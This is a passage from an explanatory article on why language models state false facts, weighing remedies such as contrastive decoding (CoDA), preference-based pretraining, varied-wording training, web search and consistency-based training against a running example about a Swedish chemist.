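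The company could do part of this with the answers it already has. For each question, it could list the most common related answer and any false version that circulates online, then count how often models give each one. For a question about Wennmark, both would be Uppsala, which is the usual university of Swedish chemists and also the dictionary's error, so the list alone couldn't identify the cause. Questions where the two differ would be more useful.

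### Measuring the effect of size

To settle whether larger models make fewer of these errors, researchers would need models that differ only in size. They could train models with one, ten and a hundred billion parameters on the same open text, in the same order, and save copies of each at regular intervals. Comparing the copies would show whether larger models avoid an error or go through the same stages as smaller ones earlier in training.

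The researchers would first count how often each fact, its common rival and any contradictory version appeared in the text. Each model would then answer each question about these facts many times with permission to abstain and many times without. The researchers would also use repeated probe questions to find out which facts each model had stored, covering both steps of any two-hop question.

The researchers would then report each kind of error as a share of the questions that could produce it. For overshadowing, these are questions about rare facts that the model has stored but that compete with a more common fact. For failed combinations, they are two-hop questions where the model can state both facts. Comparing the forced answers would keep differences in how often models decline to answer from affecting the results.

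If the overshadowing law holds at larger sizes, larger models will store more rare facts but wrongly give the common answer to a greater share of questions about the ones they have stored. If that share falls instead, the law applies only to small models or short training runs. When the training data contains contradictory versions of a fact, larger models should make fewer errors if the false versions differ from one another, but not if many pages repeat the same one.

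## What the remedies show about the causes

How a remedy corrects a false answer is a clue to what caused the error. If a model starts giving the correct answer, Lund, without any new information, the fact was probably already in its weights. If it answers Lund only after reading Wennmark's obituary, the fact may have been missing. But most remedies change several things at once, so their success can have more than one explanation.

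### Subtracting the common answer

Zhang and colleagues designed CoDA to correct overshadowing while a model is writing, without retraining it. The method masks one token of the question and has the model predict the next word again. It repeats this with other tokens until it finds one that seems to have too little influence on the prediction. It then scores each plausible next word $y$ by subtracting the log-probability that survives without that token:

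$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X').$$

$X$ is the full question and $X'$ is the masked one. The model outputs the word with the highest score. A word is plausible if it is at least 1% as probable as the top candidate, which keeps very unlikely words from being chosen on the ratio alone. Words that fall below this limit only when the token is masked get a slightly different score.

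In one of the group's examples, a Qwen chatbot was asked for a very famous African machine learning researcher, and it answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The following probabilities are invented, and each name counts as one word.

| Candidate | Full question | "African" masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Moustapha Cissé | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

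Bengio is initially five times as probable as Cissé, who is Senegalese, but Bengio would be just as likely an answer without the word "African". Subtraction removes Bengio's advantage, and the model answers Cissé.

A candidate can score highly and still be wrong, because the score measures only how much the candidate depends on the masked word. If Nelson Mandela had a probability of 0.08 with the full question and 0.007 with "African" masked, his score would be 2.44. The model would then name him, although he did no research in machine learning.

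Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models from 2023. The table gives the percentage of right answers without and with the method.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, synthetic statements | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |
| Overshadow, times of events | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |

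The headline gains of 27.9, 18.3 and 13.1 points are the best result on each of the three tests, so they combine results from the two models. Only Overshadow, the researchers' own test, concerns rare facts that compete with common ones. In NQ-Swap, the model gets a passage in which a random name has replaced the true answer, and is marked correct if it repeats the replacement. In MemoTrap, the model is asked to give familiar proverbs unfamiliar endings, such as "thoughts" after "Actions speak louder than". Both tests show that memory can override a prompt, but a model that does better on them doesn't necessarily state fewer falsehoods about the world.

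CoDA's gains on Overshadow are good evidence that common facts compete with rare ones. CoDA adds no facts, so the right answer must already have been among the plausible candidates. However, the gains shrank as the common fact became more popular or the shared wording longer. If this competition were the only obstacle, subtraction should work however strong the common fact is. The smaller gains suggest that the distinguishing words had also lost some of their effect, so the rare fact was weakly stored as well as outcompeted.

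CoDA only slightly improved Llama 2's answers to ordinary factual questions. The model's score rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, which collects real search queries. Zhang and colleagues present these results to show that the method does no harm. The small gains could also mean that few of the model's everyday errors came from overshadowing, or that CoDA failed to detect the ones that did. CoDA's accuracy in predicting hallucinations was between 18% and 53%, depending on the test. The group leaves larger models to future work, so it is unclear whether current chatbots would gain as much.

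CoDA should behave differently when the model hasn't learned the fact. If a model has learned nothing about Wennmark, masking her name should barely change its probabilities, so every university should score close to zero and tiny differences would decide the answer. CoDA would then replace a guess of Uppsala, which is right for 60% of Swedish chemists, with a nearly random choice.

Contradictory training data could also mislead CoDA. Suppose the biographical dictionary had named Stockholm instead of Uppsala, and the model gives Stockholm and Lund a probability of 0.45 each. With Wennmark's name masked, the probabilities fall to the general pattern of 0.15 for Stockholm and 0.25 for Lund. Stockholm's score is 1.10 and Lund's is 0.59. CoDA would choose Stockholm, the false answer, because it is less typical.

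### Adding the truth and lowering its rivals

Another remedy changes the model's weights. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that a factual hallucination combines a low probability for the true answer with a high probability for a false one. They therefore continued the pretraining of several open models to make the false answers less probable and to teach the true ones.

To find the false answers, they had each model list its most probable answers to many questions of the same type, such as questions about capitals. They pooled the 20 that came up most often and paired each question's right answer with five wrong ones from this pool. The training loss is

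$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(o_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(o_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l)}\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}.$$

$o_w$ is the right answer and $o_l$ the wrong one. $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ is S-shaped, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first part of the loss falls whenever the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one, even if both become less probable. The second part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$, is the ordinary next-token loss on the true statement.

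Liu and colleagues also trained with each part alone, so their effects can be compared. The first column of figures in the table shows how often the right answer was among the original model's 50 most probable answers, and the other columns show accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Right answer in original top 50 | Original | Pairs only | True statements only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
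| Qwen3 4B, PopQA | 31.6 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 37.1 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 48.7 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, Wikidata | 67.0 | 20.7 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, Wikidata | 70.4 | 24.0 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikidata | 74.1 | 27.6 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 64.7 |

The combined method did best in every row, which seems to support competition as a cause. But the researchers trained the models on about 13,000 of PopQA's 14,000 questions, so the PopQA scores mostly measure how well the models learned answers supplied in training. That training would also correct errors caused by missing facts.

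Training on the pairs alone is more informative. Liu and colleagues note that when the right answer starts with a very low probability, this training tends to lower the wrong answer's probability instead of raising the right one's. If the right answer had been only slightly less probable than its rivals, accuracy should have improved. Accuracy fell on PopQA in all three models but rose by 13 to 27 points on the Wikidata questions, where the right answer was in the original top 50 far more often.

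That pattern fits a mixture of causes, in which making a rival answer less likely helps only if the model has a right answer to replace it. The two tests differ in other ways too. Training on pairs also did some damage on PopQA, where it cut the share of questions with a right answer in Qwen3 4B's top 50 from 32% to 18%.

Even finding the right answer in a model's top 50 is weak evidence that the model stored the fact. When Liu and colleagues asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. They conclude that the model retained a latent memory of the answer. But many provinces share their capital's name, so a model never trained on text about Yungay could also have listed it.

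### Varying the wording of a fact

Varied wording helps models use what they learn, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether varied wording also protects facts from later training. The researchers taught small Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training either repeated the statement in two fixed formats or used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

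The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the relevant fact without answering the question. After repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy. After varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

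After training on repeated statements, the models could state the fact but had trouble using it, so a missing fact can't explain the gap. Longer training on the repeated statement didn't help them apply it. Training on 24 varied prompts reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though the prompts only restated the fact or asked for it, so the models didn't need to read the conclusions in training.

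Varied wording also helped the models remember earlier facts. After learning 20 facts in sequence, Qwen3 4B correctly answered 46% of the questions about the first 19 when every fact had been taught through varied examples, and 1% when every fact had been taught through repeated statements. In a further experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. It correctly answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact when the later facts came as varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they came as repeated statements. The wording used to teach the first fact made no clear difference.

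The model had not entirely lost the forgotten facts. In 54 cases after repeated training, it failed every question about a fact, yet the log-probability of the original statement typically kept 69% of the increase from when the model learned it. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact learned later. These errors look like the result of competition in which the newest fact, rather than the most common one, displaces the correct answer, much as "vermilion" spread to descriptions of sand in the experiments at Google DeepMind.

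O'Neill and colleagues point out that repeated statements change the weights more than varied examples do, so the size of the change may explain part of the result. The probability of a single sentence also doesn't show that the model could still recover the fact. The training also damaged other abilities. Even with varied examples, the score on a short test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

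If the result carries over to pretraining, a model would answer questions about Wennmark better after training on ten different wordings of her obituary than on ten word-for-word copies.

### Search and supplied documents

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. A document that states the needed fact should correct the error whether the model never learned the fact or knows it but usually gives a more common one, because the right answer is now in the prompt. For the same reason, it should help with some two-hop questions. When Hu and colleagues supplied both scientists' profiles in TrapQA, errors almost disappeared. Such a correction therefore shows that the model can use the fact, but not why it failed without the document.

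Search results don't always contain the fact a model needs. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in *HalluHard* on open-ended questions, each with two follow-ups, and told them to cite sources. An automated judge looked up each source to check whether it existed and supported the claim. For programming questions, the judge instead looked for software packages and functions that don't exist. The table gives hallucination rates (%) for the two models tested both with and without search.

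| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

GPT-5.2 used its reasoning mode in both conditions. Developers have since released stronger models, so the rates are out of date. The rates also include true claims with wrong citations, so they don't measure false statements alone. They still show that search helps less than one might expect, and in two of the eight comparisons the rate was slightly higher with search.

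In the answers to research questions, search fixed most of the bad references. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, as one would expect if the models had invented papers because they lacked the details of real ones. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's.

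Those remaining errors may have come from missing information rather than from the models ignoring what they read. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may have read only a title and summary, then guessed the details. The fact would then have been missing from both the weights and the prompt.

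The prompt can also contain the model's own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A model that has given an incorrect reference may therefore need more than one search to correct itself.

Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure and invented works of art and research papers. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. Jung and Gonen, by contrast, found that their models abstained at similar rates on rare and invented concepts. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in training to encourage a guess but not enough to support a right answer. If so, a model can be more prone to false answers about a subject it has partly learned than about one it has never encountered, as in Claude's false answer about Andrej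 Karpathy's papers.

### When the documents disagree

Search can also add contradictory sources to the prompt. If it returns both Wennmark's obituary and the biographical dictionary, the model has every fact it needs but must still choose between Lund and Uppsala.

Schuster and colleagues studied this choice with 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, places and organisations. They first measured how probable each answer was without any sources, then added a source to each table and measured the change. Besides the preference for institutions over individuals, they found a preference for sources with more readers or followers.

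Repeating a social media user's table reversed the models' preference for institutions, with an average shift of 30 percentage points towards that user's version. The shift was 34 points when the second copy came from a different user, but only 6 points when both users' names appeared above a single table. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported a claim.

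When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which let models signal the conflict, nine of the 13 gave it an average probability of 20% or less. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original preferences.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, even for kinds of source that the training hadn't included. However, the training restores a preference for certain sources, which can themselves be wrong. If a government register had copied the dictionary's error, the trained model might favour Uppsala more firmly than before.

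These results show that contradictions in a prompt can cause errors even when no fact is missing. They also suggest that search won't reliably correct errors that many websites share. If ten sites have copied "Uppsala" from the dictionary, a search may return several of them, and the prompt will then have the same imbalance as the training data.

### Checking related facts

Misleading context can make a model wrong even on questions it otherwise answers consistently, though consistency is sometimes taken as a sign that a model knows a fact. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompt, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

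They suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts. Their measure, neighbour-consistency belief, combines how often the model answers the main question correctly with how often it answers $m$ related questions correctly:

$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

Suppose a model always answers that Wennmark studied at Lund, and correctly names her field 90% of the time, her supervisor 80% and her birthplace 10%. The score is $(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.42. An ordinary average would be 0.60. Because the formula multiplies the rates, one related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

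Xu and colleagues then compared facts with high and low scores in four models, using only questions the models had originally answered with perfect consistency. In some tests, the models saw a wrong answer presented as coming from other chatbots. In others, the supposed chatbots made true statements about a rival answer, such as Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. This interference reduced accuracy by 11% to 19% for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 23% to 29% for the 35% with the lowest.

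True statements about a rival add no evidence for the wrong answer, so errors after them resemble overshadowing, or the way mentioning *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually reduced these errors, which suggests that it could still retrieve the original fact. But facts with high scores may concern subjects that the training text covers more fully, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing Wennmark's supervisor makes a model's memory of her university more secure.

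A training experiment tested the idea more directly. The researchers took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B couldn't answer and taught them to the model with paraphrased questions and answers. They then trained a copy to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came first. The two versions scored 92.4% and 93.0% on the ordinary questions. With interfering text in the prompt, the first averaged 30.9% and the second 60.6%. Since both had learned the facts, they differed in how well they could use them when the prompt favoured a different answer.

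This remedy may make search less effective, because a model that learns to keep its answer whatever the prompt contains may also ignore a document that corrects it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their training could reinforce false information in this way. The consistency score has a related weakness, since calculating it requires the right answers to all the questions. A false biography, such as the dictionary's version of Wennmark's life, would also pass a simpler check of whether a model's answers fit together, if it were coherent.

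### Remedies that separate the explanations

The remedies differ in how much information they add. The table gives their likely effects on a wrong answer about Wennmark under each possible explanation.

| Cause of the error | Subtracting the masked prediction | Training on more wordings | Supplying correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Close to a random guess | Supplies the fact | Corrects the error |
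| A common fact overrides it | Corrects the error if the trace is strong enough | Strengthens the rare fact | Corrects the error |
| The training text contradicts itself | Favours the less typical version, true or false | Helps if the true version gains more support | Corrects the error unless other documents disagree |
| The model doesn't combine two facts | Little effect | Little effect unless the new text combines them | Often corrects the error |

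Subtractive methods such as CoDA best distinguish between the explanations because they add no facts. Researchers could test CoDA on questions about the invented chemists from a controlled training run, comparing chemists whose universities appeared in the training text with those whose universities did not. If CoDA helped equally often with both groups, its gains would come from discouraging common answers rather than recovering stored ones. Training a model to assign lower probability to its most likely wrong answers could serve the same purpose, provided that this training never included the right answers.

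Supplying correct documents helps under all four explanations, and so does abstention, which prevents a false statement whatever its cause. These remedies are therefore the most useful when the cause is unknown, but their success reveals the least about it. Training on varied wordings is somewhat more informative. It can reveal poor access if the model could already recite the fact, as in the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, but in ordinary use it also supplies missing facts and makes rare ones more common in the training data.
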